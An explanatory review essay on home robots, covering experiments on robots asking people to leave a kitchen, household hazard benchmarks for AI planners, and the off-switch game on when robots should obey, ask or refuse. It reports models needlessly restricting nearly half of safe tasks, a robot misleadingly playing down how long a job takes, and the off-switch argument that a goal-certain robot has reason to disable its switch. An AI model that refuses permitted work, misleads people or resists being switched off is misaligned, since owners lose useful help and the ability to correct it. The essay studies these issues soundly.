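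The same researchers gave a milder account in 2022, when they introduced a follow-up experiment and described commands as potentially effective but unacceptable, and polite requests as acceptable but not effective. Polite requests can fairly be called ineffective in that fewer than half of the participants gave way at home. But the earlier data give little support for the idea that commands are more effective though less acceptable, since they seem to have done worse than polite requests on both measures.

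The link between perceived power and compliance also differed between the station and the home. Participants rated on a five-point scale how far the robot, rather than they, controlled the situation. At the station, each extra point of robot power multiplied the odds of a more compliant answer to a harsh request by about four (e^1.39). At home, each extra point cut the odds of a more compliant answer to a friendly request by about three quarters (e^−1.42). Babel and colleagues suggest that people see themselves as the robot's superior at home and resist when it seems to take over.

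That is plausible, but these are correlations. One question was who had asserted themselves, and someone who had just decided to step aside would naturally answer "the robot", so the station result is partly a product of how it was measured. The home result goes in the opposite direction, which makes it more interesting, but it would be good to see it replicated.

### Reactance

Psychologists call this kind of resistance reactance. When a person feels that someone is trying to take away a choice she believes is hers, she may get angry, think of arguments for the opposite view, or refuse in order to show that she still can. A perceived threat to her autonomy triggers this reaction, so a request can provoke it even if she has no objection to what the robot wants. For example, someone who was about to leave the kitchen anyway might stay because a robot ordered her out.

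In the home study, about a third of participants said they wouldn't leave at all when the robot used a command or a threat. The wording probably caused some of these refusals, because the food was equally at risk when the robot asked nicely. But a person may also refuse simply because they don't want the food to burn, so a refusal alone doesn't prove reactance.

An earlier experiment by Roubroeks and colleagues (2010), in which a robot advised people on saving energy, provides similar evidence. Babel and colleagues report that participants had more negative thoughts when the robot told them what they had to do than when it made suggestions, and that the effect was larger when the robot's goals differed from their own. Assertive home robots may provoke this stronger reaction, since a robot only needs to insist when its task already conflicts with the person's goal.

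Reactance also weakens the emergency argument. If a robot nags its owner about the floor until she switches it off, it can't warn her about smoke. Nobody has measured how often this would happen, and the nine participants only imagined switching the robot off. Still, the risk gives designers a reason to make the robot undemanding outside emergencies, so that people keep it on and take its rare interruptions seriously.

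### Politeness first, and then what?

People rarely make a demand in one sentence. They ask, and if that fails they give a reason or become firmer. The 2022 follow-up experiment tested whether a robot could do the same. It used a virtual-reality headset instead of written descriptions, and its 57 participants were mostly psychology students.

Each participant stood in a virtual kitchen and sorted tableware onto a shelf. They had eight seconds to place each item before another was added to the pile. When nine items remained, a humanoid robot about as tall as a person came in and said that it would like to continue cleaning there. It then made a request, followed by a second of a different type if the participant hadn't moved within ten seconds. The requests could be a polite appeal, a reminder that the participant would get a clean kitchen, or a command, which gave six possible ordered pairs.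 A control group heard no request. Everyone went through the scene twice.

In the first round, participants found the robot more acceptable, polite and trustworthy when it didn't open with a command. In the second round, these differences were no longer significant. People may have got used to the robot, or their first impressions may have depended on the situation being new.

Compliance was mostly between 40% and 60%, and did not differ significantly between the strategies in either round. This is weak evidence that the wording makes no difference, because each group had only seven to nine people. In a group of eight, the difference between 40% and 60% is less than two people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

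The interviews afterwards are more informative about why people moved. Most participants (61%) thought their own task mattered more than the robot's, and only 12% thought the reverse, so some of those who stepped aside must have done so for a task they considered less important. One woman said the robot had seemed very determined and would otherwise have kept bothering her for another five minutes. An experimenter would record this as a success for the robot's strategy, although for her, moving was the easiest way to get rid of a nuisance.

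*It Will Not Take Long!* (Babel, Hock and colleagues, 2022) followed 103 people through six online conflicts with a robot over two sessions. The robot either appealed, commanded or played down its request, and it either thanked people who complied or didn't. Playing down the request and then thanking the person was the most effective combination, and the only one for which people said they would comply with the robot about as often as with a member of their household. Trust in the robot rose over time.

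The effect of thanking seems to depend heavily on timing. Thanks after someone has moved acknowledges a favour, whereas the presumptuous thanks in the earlier study treated the favour as already granted. Playing down the request succeeded, but that result is harder to welcome because the robot may be misleading people. Saying that cleaning will take two minutes gives the person useful information if it is true, but misleads her if the job takes ten. The false claim may work just as well until she notices, and a maker that optimised only for compliance would have no reason to prefer the honest version.

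### Asking before coming close

Another experiment used a real robot and compared asking with not asking. In *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025), 20 people each sat at a small table and solved dot-to-dot puzzles. Red tape on the floor marked a comfort zone that reached about a metre from the chair. Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, had to cross the tape to scan the person's puzzle.

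Each participant experienced four versions in varying order. In two, the robot stopped and asked whether it could cross the line. In the other two, it crossed without asking and ended up about half a metre away. In one version of each pair, the robot also explained that it had to come closer to collect information for its next task. After each version, participants answered six questions on topics such as how predictable the robot was and how comfortable they felt, and the researchers averaged the answers into a trust score.

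Participants trusted the robot more when it asked permission (p < 0.001; a difference this large would be very unlikely if asking had no effect). Explanations made no significant difference (p = 0.49), whether or not the robot had asked. One participant compared the request to a visitor at the door asking to come in. Another was offended when the robot crossed without permission, and hesitated to show it the drawing. Several thought the robot had become ruder, and one heard a "sassy tone", though the researchers had changed only a few words.

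The finding that asking helps is plausible, but the experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers had told participants that no robot should cross the line, so a robot that crossed without asking was also breaking a rule. Asking gives the person a decision, warns her what will happen next and sounds polite, and it is unclear how much each of these contributed. One participant thought an explanation beforehand could have helped even if the robot had then crossed without permission, which suggests that the warning accounts for part of the effect.

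The result for explanations is weaker evidence than it seems. When the robot crossed without asking, it explained itself only afterwards, and participants complained that this was too late to reassure them. When it did ask, the task was so simple that some felt they needed no explanation. With 20 people, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. Explanations might work considerably better if the robot gave them in advance, for something the person didn't already understand.

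Welzel and colleagues had an experimenter operate Pepper by remote control throughout. This kept the versions consistent, but it also meant the robot never misheard an answer or stopped in the wrong place. A home robot that asks politely and then misunderstands "no" would presumably lose some of the trust it gained by asking.

### Knowing whom the robot is acting for

People may be more willing to yield to a robot if they know that somebody needs its task done. In *The Human Behind the Robot*, Babel, Hock and colleagues (2024) asked 86 people from several countries how likely they would be to give a robot priority in eleven written conflict scenarios. In one, a friend's household robot asks a guest to leave the kitchen so it can clean.

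In two of the conflicts, both outside the home, the researchers varied whether a person was visible. Participants were 14 percentage points more likely to let a telepresence robot go first at a lift when someone was connected to it, using it to see and speak from a distance. They were 20 points more likely to leave a parking space to a self-driving car with passengers than to an empty car. The versions with a visible person always came second, so participants could probably see the comparison and may have adjusted their answers to fit.

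Babel and colleagues argue from this that people overlook the human whom a robot represents. An empty car may be on its way to collect a family, and someone who pushes ahead of a robot in a queue may be pushing ahead of its disabled owner. One participant said, "The robot can wait. I am a human." The researchers suggest giving robots the benefit of the doubt when it isn't obvious whom they serve, but also worry about wealthy people sending several robots to queue for them.

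In public places this has some appeal, but it seems like a poor default for a home. The person in the kitchen may be the one the robot is supposed to serve, and then there is nobody else to defer to. If someone else requested the job, it would be more useful for the robot to tell her who it was, so that she could take the matter up with that person instead of the robot.

### Is designing for compliance compatible with the user's control?

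These experiments mostly treat compliance as the robot's success, so when a person calmly decides to go on cooking, the robot is counted as having failed. This makes sense for testing whether a strategy works, but compliance is a poor measure of whether the person is in control, because control includes being able to say no without much trouble.

The strategies also work in different ways. An accurate explanation gives the person a reason she can weigh against her own. Asking for something small first works because people who have agreed once feel committed and find it harder to refuse the next request. Repetition works, if at all, by making refusal tiresome. One way to judge a strategy is to ask whether it would still work if the person knew exactly what the robot was doing and why. A good explanation would, but the two-step request would probably fail or work less well. Babel and colleagues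 recommend the two-step request for homes because people complied with it and didn't mind it, but not minding a technique is a fairly weak form of consent if people haven't noticed it.

The researchers say a robot should be assertive only for goals that the user and society consider appropriate, and must never use force. They also propose asking owners on delivery how assertive they want the robot to be. This is sensible for someone who lives alone, but in a shared home, the person who answers may not be the one the robot tells to move. The researchers expect that some owners who decline at first will change their minds once they see how little a robot gets done if it always defers. That is possible, but the data can't show it because they come from single encounters.

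The virtual-reality study went further and called compliance of 90% to 100% undesirable for a home robot outside emergencies. That is probably right, but a lower figure isn't reassuring on its own, because a household could give way only half the time and still do so on the wrong occasions. Ideally, people would move when the robot has a good reason and stay put when it doesn't. None of the kitchen experiments can show whether they do, because the robot always had the same reason, a dirty floor.

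A robot therefore seems able to assert itself and still leave the user in control if it asks once, gives a true reason, says whose request it is carrying out and accepts the answer. It would finish fewer floors on time than a robot that pressed harder, but the experiments give little reason to think the difference would be large.

### What imagined conflicts can prove

Most of this evidence comes from people responding to hypothetical situations, not dealing with a real robot while cooking or hosting guests. In the online home study, only 9% of participants owned a robot, and all of those robots were vacuum cleaners. Participants' answers show what they think they would do, which may differ from what they would do in practice.

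Babel and colleagues defend the method as a way to reject bad ideas before anyone builds them, and they cite earlier work in which people reacted similarly to imagined and real encounters with robots. It works reasonably well for this purpose, because there is little reason to expect people who dislike a robot's command when they read about it to enjoy it at home. It is much less reliable for estimating how many people would give way. A heavy machine at close range might intimidate some people into moving, while others might lose patience after repeated encounters, and it is hard to guess which effect would be larger.

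The little evidence from real encounters doesn't favour insistent robots. Babel and colleagues summarise a doorway experiment in which a small robot silently claimed the right of way. People gave way in only half of the encounters, and some would have preferred the robot to ask. Babel and colleagues also cite a field study in which a cleaning robot at a railway station asked passers-by to step aside. Most of those who met it considered assertive behaviour inappropriate. Neither study took place in a home, where people have more right to object and will meet the same robot again the next day.

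## Which robot decisions cause accidents in the home?

A home robot becomes dangerous when it acts on a mistake while moving or while holding something hot, sharp or poisonous, whereas one that keeps asking to use the kitchen floor is mostly a nuisance. The mistake can arise at several points.

- The robot perceives the scene wrongly. For example, it takes a bottle of drain cleaner for lemonade.
- It sees the scene correctly but misjudges what the person wants. A man reaches out to steady himself, and the robot hands him a pan.
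- It knows what the person wants but chooses a bad action, such as bringing a woman her tablets again when she has forgotten that she already took them.
- It chooses a reasonable action at the wrong moment. Moving a walking frame aside is fine while its owner is asleep, but not while she is getting up.

A home robot may injure people by hitting them, knocking them over, spilling hot water on them, or giving them something poisonous. It may also leave an object where somebody trips over it an hour later. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) gives the related example of a robot that completes its task but leaves a fire hazard behind.

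*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a set of simulated tests for the AI models that control robots, divides the dangers similarly. It separates failures of vision (poor lighting, a blocked view) and bad instructions (ambiguous, contradictory or malicious ones) from physical hazards such as using too much force or doing steps in the wrong order. The separation is useful because the remedies differ; for example, a better camera won't help if a robot sees the tablets clearly but brings them twice.

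Ordinary accident statistics give some idea of which robot mistakes would matter most. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites nearly 250,000 preventable deaths in the United States in 2023. Typically more than half of such deaths happen at home, and the leading causes are falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning. These figures describe life without home robots, but a robot that fetches and carries could contribute to most of these kinds of accidents.

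### Decisions and mechanical faults

A robot can drop a kettle because a motor in its hand fails. It can also let go of the kettle because its planner concludes that a child with outstretched arms wants to take it. In the second case every part works as designed, and an inspection afterwards would find nothing broken. (Someone who breaks into a robot's software could also cause any of these injuries on purpose.)

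Engineers can guard against broken parts by estimating how often a part fails and adding a spare. If two independent brakes each fail once in a thousand uses, both will fail together about once in a million. This method doesn't work for a planner, because if an AI model misjudges one scene in a thousand, a second copy will misjudge the same scenes and add almost no protection. A robot that mistakes a glass door for an opening will also probably repeat the mistake every time it comes to that door.

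For this reason, ISO's 2014 standard for personal care robots lists incorrect autonomous decisions as a separate hazard, alongside hazards such as hot surfaces and stored energy. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) summarises a similar argument by the safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf, who criticises applying methods built for random hardware failures to complex AI systems. She would assess the whole system within a defined set of operating conditions. For a home robot, these might be one floor, no stairs and no children under five. A maker could then test the robot's decisions under those conditions, although households would find it hard to keep to them at all times, for example when a young grandchild visits.

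Azeem and colleagues also use the "Swiss cheese" model, which compares safety measures to slices of cheese with holes in them. An accident happens when the holes line up. In the kettle case, the slices might be the planner's decision, a speed limit, a distance sensor that stops the wheels, and a lid. The lid doesn't depend on the planner, so it will still hold back most of the water when the planner is wrong.

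### A robot with hot water meets a child

Suppose a robot is carrying a kettle of hot water at 1 m/s when a child appears in a doorway two metres ahead and walks towards it at the same speed. They will meet in one second. These figures are illustrative, but with so little time to react, none of the obvious responses is always safe.

| Response | What it depends on | How it could still hurt the child |
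|---|---|---|
| Going on | The child getting out of the way | The robot hits the child, or the child grabs the kettle |
| Stopping | Noticing the child early and braking gently | The water spills forwards, or the child walks into the robot |
| Setting the kettle down | A stable surface that the child can't reach | The child pulls over a kettle that nobody is holding |
| Backing away | Free space behind the robot | The child follows, or the robot hits someone behind it |

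Continuing is the worst option, because it relies on a small child to behave sensibly. Stopping seems the best first move, but braking harder shortens the stopping distance and tilts the water more. The stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. During steady braking, the water surface tilts by an angle whose tangent is a/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²). From a speed of 1 m/s, a hard stop at 4 m/s² takes 12.5 centimetres but tilts the water by about 22 degrees, towards the child. A gentle stop at 1 m/s² tilts it by about 6 degrees but takes half a metre and a full second. In practice, the water would at first slosh higher than it does during steady braking.

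Once the robot has stopped, it can hold the kettle upright and away from the child, say that it is hot, and call an adult. If the child keeps coming and the space behind is clear, it can back away slowly. Setting the kettle down makes sense if the robot can reach a high worktop. On the floor or a low table, the kettle is probably more dangerous than in the robot's hand.

The robot makes its most useful decisions before it reaches the doorway. It can close the lid and travel at 0.5 m/s. At that speed, it can stop gently in 12.5 centimetres instead of 50. If it always carries hot liquids this way, these precautions help even when it doesn't recognise a child.

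*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on choices of this kind. A model can proceed, refuse, ask for missing information, carry out the task under constraints, recover from a failure on its own, or hand over to a human. Bringing hot water through a house with children would most naturally call for constraints, since the request is legitimate but the robot has to slow down and keep its distance. In sequences that called for constraints, even when GPT-6 Astra chose the right type of response and identified the risk correctly, the action or constraints it proposed were inadequate in 27.1% of cases.

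### Why the robot's body matters

The same wrong decision can cause a bruise or a broken bone, depending on the robot's weight, speed and shape. A hypothetical 30 kg robot moving at 1 m/s has 15 joules of kinetic energy (½ × 30 × 1²). If a hypothetical 70 kg humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 480 joules (70 × 9.81 × 0.7), 32 times as much.

Most of the difference comes from the fall rather than the weight. If the 30 kg robot were tall enough for its centre of mass to drop by the same 0.7 metres, it would release about 206 joules, almost 14 times its energy at walking pace. A low, wide robot that can hardly tip over avoids most of this danger regardless of its planner's decisions.

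Energy alone doesn't predict an injury. The floor may absorb most of the energy of a fall, while a push with much less energy could send a frail person down the stairs. A hard edge does more damage than a padded arm, and even a slow robot can crush a hand against a wall.

A robot's body also affects which decisions are safe. Engineers want a robot to have a safe state for when something goes wrong, such as standing still or sitting down, in which it is unlikely to hurt anyone. A wheeled robot with a low centre of mass usually reaches a safe state when its wheels stop. A two-legged robot generally needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power in front of the child could make the robot fall and drop the kettle.

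*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies, most of which concern physical safety, including joints that give way on contact and control methods that cope with falls and hardware failures. These measures are valuable because planners still often make bad decisions, and the measures can make those decisions less harmful.

### When the robot warns and the person has to act

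A robot can also judge a danger correctly and still fail to prevent an accident. Menon's *Considering human/machine interactions*, in guidance published by the University of York, discusses the Care-O-bot, a mobile robot that reminds people to take their medication and warns them when they have left an appliance on. Its designers want to help people do things for themselves, so if the oven is on, the robot tells the user but leaves her to switch it off.

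This design protects her autonomy, but the warning has no effect unless she acts on it. She might not, especially if she is sure she turned the oven off. She may also have stopped listening to the robot. Menon argues that people ignore or switch off robots that interrupt too often or otherwise behave inappropriately. A decision that seemed harmless at the time, such as repeatedly offering her tea, could therefore cause a fire.

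Menon proposes that the robot track how well the user is tolerating it. When the user's tolerance falls below a set threshold, the robot drops or delays less important messages, lowers its voice and approaches more slowly, so that the user will still respond to a warning about the oven. Menon says that an experiment has shown the link between a robot's social behaviour and its safety. Some of the supporting evidence comes from other settings, including drivers who wanted to be able to turn off an irritating speed warning even though they agreed that it would help.

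The principle is sensible, and it fits the kitchen experiments, in which some participants said they would switch a pushy robot off. But someone has to decide in advance which messages can wait. Menon counts offers of food and drink as routine, although a frail person who forgets to drink in hot weather can become seriously ill. Relying on the user's response also works much better for some people than for others. For someone with advanced dementia, a cooker that turns itself off may be safer, since it depends on neither a robot's judgement nor the person's response.

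### Can robot planners recognise household hazards?

The AI models that plan a robot's actions used to accept almost any dangerous order. The best current ones rarely do, but they still overlook hazards that nobody mentions, and they are often cautious when there is no danger. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations, generated videos or written scenes.

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine agent designs on 750 tasks in simulated rooms, 450 of them hazardous. With GPT-4, the design that refused most often rejected only 10% of the hazardous tasks with explicit instructions, and six designs refused none. Some designs did little damage, but often because they failed at tasks in general. CoELA, for example, carried out few of the dangerous instructions but also left 96% of the longer tasks unfinished.

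Azeem and colleagues asked four chatbots from December 2023 to rate tasks for a robot as acceptable or unacceptable. They counted a chatbot as unsafe if it approved even one harmful task, and all four did. CoPilot approved one and HuggingChat approved ten. The only harmful task that all four approved was taking away a disabled person's mobility aid without permission, perhaps because the instruction described it as moving objects into a corner. The researchers ran each test only once, so the exact counts mean little, but the result shows that a model can miss a serious harm if the instruction doesn't mention it.

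These models are now very old, and the newest ones do much better on openly harmful requests. In tests by Cui and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 never complied with one, and GPT-6 Astra complied with about 1% or less. But RoboBrain2.0-7B, a small model built for robots, complied with 24.8% of requests that came with a single picture and 83.5% of those with a sequence of pictures. A maker who wants a fast model that runs on the robot itself may be tempted to choose a small one.

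Results from a physical test are less reassuring than these figures for the leading models. *Inspect Robots* (2026) had six AI models control a pair of real robot arms and gave them four unsafe instructions, 20 times each. Four of the six refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials, which is a low standard for such an order.

#### Hazards nobody mentions

People are far more likely to ask a robot to heat up dinner without mentioning the metal spoon in the bowl than to ask it to hurt someone. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 161 simulated household tasks with 388 risks like the spoon, and tests whether the agent deals with each one at the right time. For example, wiping a dirty plate counts only if the agent does it before putting the apple on the plate.

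With a general reminder to think about safety, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% of them safely. Lu and colleagues write that safe completion stayed below 40%, but their table lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 42.5%. GPT-4o took the necessary precaution beforehand in only 16.7% of the cases that required one, but cleaned up or switched things off afterwards in 81.5% of the cases that required it. This difference matters in a home because turning the stove off after cooking doesn't help if there was a bottle of oil on it.

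When the researchers told GPT-4o exactly which safety conditions to meet, it completed 67.5% of the tasks safely. It could often follow a precaution it was given, so the main problem was recognizing when one was needed. Prompting it to list the risks before planning left safe completions at 33.8% and reduced overall completions to 53.8%. The simulation also contained no people, so it didn't test hazards such as a child walking through a doorway.

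*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) gave models a complete written description of each room, so they didn't need vision. When judging single actions, Gemini 3 Pro caught 99.2% of the unsafe ones but also flagged almost a quarter of the safe ones. When planning whole tasks in rooms with an average of 12 hazards, it completed 78.2% safely, and the other eight models each completed fewer than 65% safely. Some of the hazards were mild, such as a fridge door left open, so a failed plan wouldn't necessarily have hurt anyone. But a real robot would also have had to find the hazards with its cameras.

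Other studies also suggest that AI models are better at recognizing hazards than at working out how to respond to them. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes tests that examine perception, planning and execution separately. Many agents perceived the hazards but failed to plan around them. Jindal and colleagues tested models on written scenes based on reports from US hospitals. In one scene, a three-year-old has taken a pill from his grandmother's case. Three leading models of 2025 identified the likely type of injury 92.3% of the time on average, but the best score for judging how an action would change the risk was 74%. The researchers work mainly at Google DeepMind and used Gemini to generate the scenes, so comparisons between Gemini and its competitors should be read with some caution.

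#### Too late, or too early

Even a correct warning can't prevent harm if it comes too late. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) marks several moments in 438 videos of robots about to cause harm, including when the danger first becomes visible, when nobody can prevent the harm any more, and the impact. The best time to warn is between when the danger becomes visible and 0.2 seconds before the harm can no longer be prevented. GPT-5.1 warned in this window in only 14% of the videos. It warned before any danger was visible in 38%, missed the danger entirely in 29%, and warned too late in the rest. Claude Opus 4.1 warned too early in 67%.

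The videos cover six parts of the home, including a balcony but, oddly, not a kitchen. Every video shows a hazard, so the test can't measure how often a model would raise a false alarm.

Pu and colleagues also built a faster monitor that uses a small model for continuous monitoring and a larger one to check unclear cases, but it still took 3.1 seconds on average. In the doorway example, the robot and the child would have met about two seconds before it finished. Accuracy also seems to be a problem. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Wang and Xu (2026) asked three models whether a robot was touching something or about to. The best model scored 56% on a measure that combines missed contacts and false alarms. A simple distance sensor wired to the brakes can't recognise a kettle, but it seems a much better last line of defence against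 collisions.

The latest models have become more cautious, perhaps too cautious. Cui and colleagues gave full marks only if a model chose the right type of response, explained the risk and proposed a workable action. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 56.1% on single pictures and 61.5% on sequences. In fewer than 5% of cases, it went ahead when it should have intervened, but it needlessly restricted 49.2% of the safe tasks with a single picture. Some of these restrictions may be matters of opinion, since independent experts disagreed with the reference answers about 6% to 8% of the time, but that rate is too low to explain why nearly half the tasks were restricted.

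Too much caution can also be dangerous. If a robot treats half its tasks as risky, its owner will probably learn to dismiss its objections, including a valid one about oil on the stove. Safety training can make this problem worse. Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 safety examples. In the test with sequences, neither model then went ahead when it should have intervened, but both wrongly restricted 71.9% of the safe tasks.

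A good plan doesn't guarantee safe movement either. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) includes simulated runs in which the robot completed its task but briefly pressed far too hard or displaced an object unrelated to the task. A test that checked only the plan or the finished task would have passed these runs.

Makers seem to be aware of these limits. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* calls the company's latest robotics model its safest and reports significant gains in following safety instructions and on a test of nearness to humans. Google DeepMind's (2026) model card for it tells users not to rely on the company's robotics models where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Taken literally, this seems to rule out household tasks such as carrying a kettle past a child.

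### Documented injuries

There are few well-documented injuries from home robots. The best-known is probably from South Korea, where newspapers reported in 2015 that a robot vacuum cleaner had sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on her floor and emergency workers had to free her. Nothing in the reports suggests that the machine was broken. It apparently treated her hair like anything else on the floor, which makes this a fairly clear case of an accident caused by wrong perception.

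Injuries at public events are poor evidence about homes, though they attract more attention. In June 2026, a humanoid kicked a child at a show in China. A person was reportedly controlling the robot remotely. If so, the accident shows that a humanoid can kick a child even under human control, not that an autonomous robot made a bad decision. That risk is relevant to home robots that company employees operate remotely.

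The small number of reports doesn't show that home robots are safe. Very few homes have a robot that can lift a kettle, and nobody publishes how many hours such robots work, so no one can calculate an injury rate. Minor accidents and near misses mostly go unreported. If someone trips over a robot vacuum cleaner, the hospital may record only a fall. Even a report that mentions the robot may omit whether a part failed, the planning software made an error or a remote operator was steering.

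Jindal and colleagues say they built their tests from ordinary injuries partly because accident reports are scarce, and add that waiting for robots to hurt people would cause enormous harm. Ordinary injuries are a reasonable substitute, but they probably leave out some accidents that only robots would cause. For example, a robot carrying hot water might fail to notice a child in the doorway, or stop so abruptly that the water lands on the child, mistakes that people rarely make.

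## When should a robot obey, ask, refuse or act on its own judgement?

When a robot's software flags an order or the robot's own plan as a possible mistake, the robot can obey, ask a person, refuse, or do what it calculates is best without asking. For most household jobs, it should probably obey or ask. Refusing makes sense when an order would seriously hurt someone, and acting without asking makes sense mainly in emergencies. The hardest cases are orders that endanger only the person giving them.

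### The case for and against each policy

The best argument for obedience is that people usually know more about their own lives than a robot does. A widow who tells a robot to leave a pile of old newspapers alone shouldn't have to explain that her husband's picture is in one of them. But orders can be careless or incomplete. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) imagine a contractor who asks a robot for one more floor plank. The robot leaves the house and rips a board off the neighbour's fence. It has followed the order, but the contractor would be as unhappy with the result as the neighbour.

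Asking first lets a person catch such a mistake before it happens, and usually takes only a few seconds. The main objection is that questions interrupt people, and the quality of the answer depends on who gives it. Asking can also be the wrong response. Briggs and Williams's team cite evidence that a robot that asks for clarification of an improper order, instead of rejecting it, can have a bad influence on the speaker and on bystanders. If a boy tells the robot to hit his sister, for example, it should refuse rather than ask "How hard?"

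Refusing can protect someone who never agreed to the risk, and often the robot only has to stand still. But the robot may be wrong about the danger, and a person who depends on it may have no other way to do the task.

It is easiest to defend a robot acting unasked when there is no time to ask or nobody able to answer, for example when someone has collapsed. Otherwise, a serious drawback is that the person can object only once the robot has started, and some actions cannot be undone.

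A sensible robot would combine these policies. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that a machine that examined every command would be inefficient, so the robot also needs a way to decide which commands to examine.

### The off-switch game

The best-known mathematical argument for asking comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which examines when a robot has a reason to let a person stop it. A robot that treats its goal as certain generally has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. The robot in the game instead aims at whatever the person wants, but is unsure what that is.

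1. The robot considers an action. Its value to the person is U, which is positive if she would want the action and negative if she wouldn't. The robot has only a probability estimate of U.
2. The robot acts at once, switches itself off (worth 0), or proposes the action and waits.
3. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
4. A rational person who knows U lets the robot go ahead only when the action is good for her.

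Acting at once is therefore worth the average of U, while waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), because she blocks the action when U is negative. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, waiting can't be worse than acting or switching off. If the robot's estimate includes both positive and negative values of U, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose a robot clearing a hallway finds a cardboard box. There is a 0.7 probability that the box is rubbish, in which case throwing it out is worth +10 to the owner. There is a 0.3 probability that it holds things she wants to keep, in which case throwing it out is worth −40. The numbers are invented for illustration.

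| What the robot does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Throws the box out | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 | −5 |
| Leaves it alone | | 0 |
| Asks, and follows a reliable answer | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 | 7 |

Asking is worth 7 only because the owner's answer depends on what is in the box. If she said yes or no at random, asking would be worth −2.5, and the robot would do better to leave the box where it is.

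#### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever kind of box it is. The robot then earns the 7 points from rubbish only when she answers correctly, and loses 12 points on average when she wrongly lets it throw out her things:

value of asking = 7(1 − e) − 12e = 7 − 19e

Asking the owner is better than doing nothing as long as her error rate, e, is below 7/19, or about 0.37. That is a generous margin, but it assumes she is as likely to approve a bad action as to refuse a good one. An owner who is on the phone and says yes to everything is wrong only 30% of the time, yet asking her is worth −5, the same as acting without asking, because all her mistakes are approvals of bad actions.

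Hadfield-Menell and Dragan's team instead assume that people err less when more is at stake. The probability that the person lets the robot go ahead is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, the owner would let the robot throw out rubbish 73% of the time but her own things less than 2%, and asking would be worth about 4.9.

That model of human error seems right for someone who answers carelessly about trivial things, but it is wrong for someone who has forgotten what is in the box, because she doesn't know the stakes are high. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also calls the model typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that this choice depends on only five statistics.

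Some people shouldn't have the final say. The original paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. It adds that the same argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. This matters for care robots, because needing help to get out of a chair is no measure of how well someone can decide what happens to her boxes.

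#### The cost of interrupting

The game doesn't account for the disruption of asking. If interrupting the owner reduces the value of asking by c, that value is 7 − 19e − c, where e is the chance that she answers wrongly. If she is wrong one time in ten, asking is worth 5.1 − c, so the robot should still ask about the box unless she is doing something very important.

Most household decisions have lower stakes. Suppose the robot is 95% sure which cupboard a mug goes in, and the score is +10 for the right cupboard, −10 for the wrong one and 0 for leaving the mug out. Putting it away without asking is worth 9 on average. Asking a perfectly reliable owner to approve the choice first is worth 9.5, so asking is worse if the interruption takes off more than half a point. If she answers wrongly more than 5% of the time, asking is worse even if the interruption takes off nothing.

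In practice c and e probably rise together, because someone who has already answered nine questions may say yes to the tenth without listening. A robot that asks about mugs therefore makes its question about the box less useful. (A later section covers which everyday tasks need confirmation.)

#### An overconfident robot

The robot will ask only if it is uncertain enough. Suppose it puts the chance that the box is rubbish at 99%, when the true figure is still 70%. It then values throwing the box out at 9.5 and asking at 9.9 − 10.3e, where e is its estimate of how often the owner answers wrongly. If e is more than about 4%, the robot will throw the box out without asking, even though doing so is really worth −5.

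A robot can also be too uncertain. In the off-switch simulations, too much uncertainty made the robot easier to correct but less useful, and this loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. A home robot has many possible actions, so the loss could be large.

A robot also can't work out from a person's behaviour alone both what she wants and how reliably she acts on it. If she keeps a box of broken toys for years, she may treasure them or may never have got round to throwing them out. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result that the two can't be separated without prior assumptions about people, so someone has to build those assumptions into the robot.

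Another difficulty is that the game treats the person as the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. In the box example, the robot could look inside. That might spare the owner a question, but it could invade her privacy, and it weakens the robot's reason to wait for her.

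Researchers have since modified the original game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) lets the robot choose between acting and asking over many steps, and its incentive to ask comes from rewards it has learned rather than from doubt about what the person wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that the robot in an earlier reformulation never learned the person's preferences. For a home, a more pressing gap is that the original game includes only one person. If the box belongs to her son, her approval alone doesn't settle what the robot should do.

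### When obedience loses value

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes an action and the person decides whether to allow it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a case where the person gives the orders and the robot chooses whether to follow them. She knows what she wants but sometimes orders something that isn't best for her, and the robot gradually learns her preferences from her orders.

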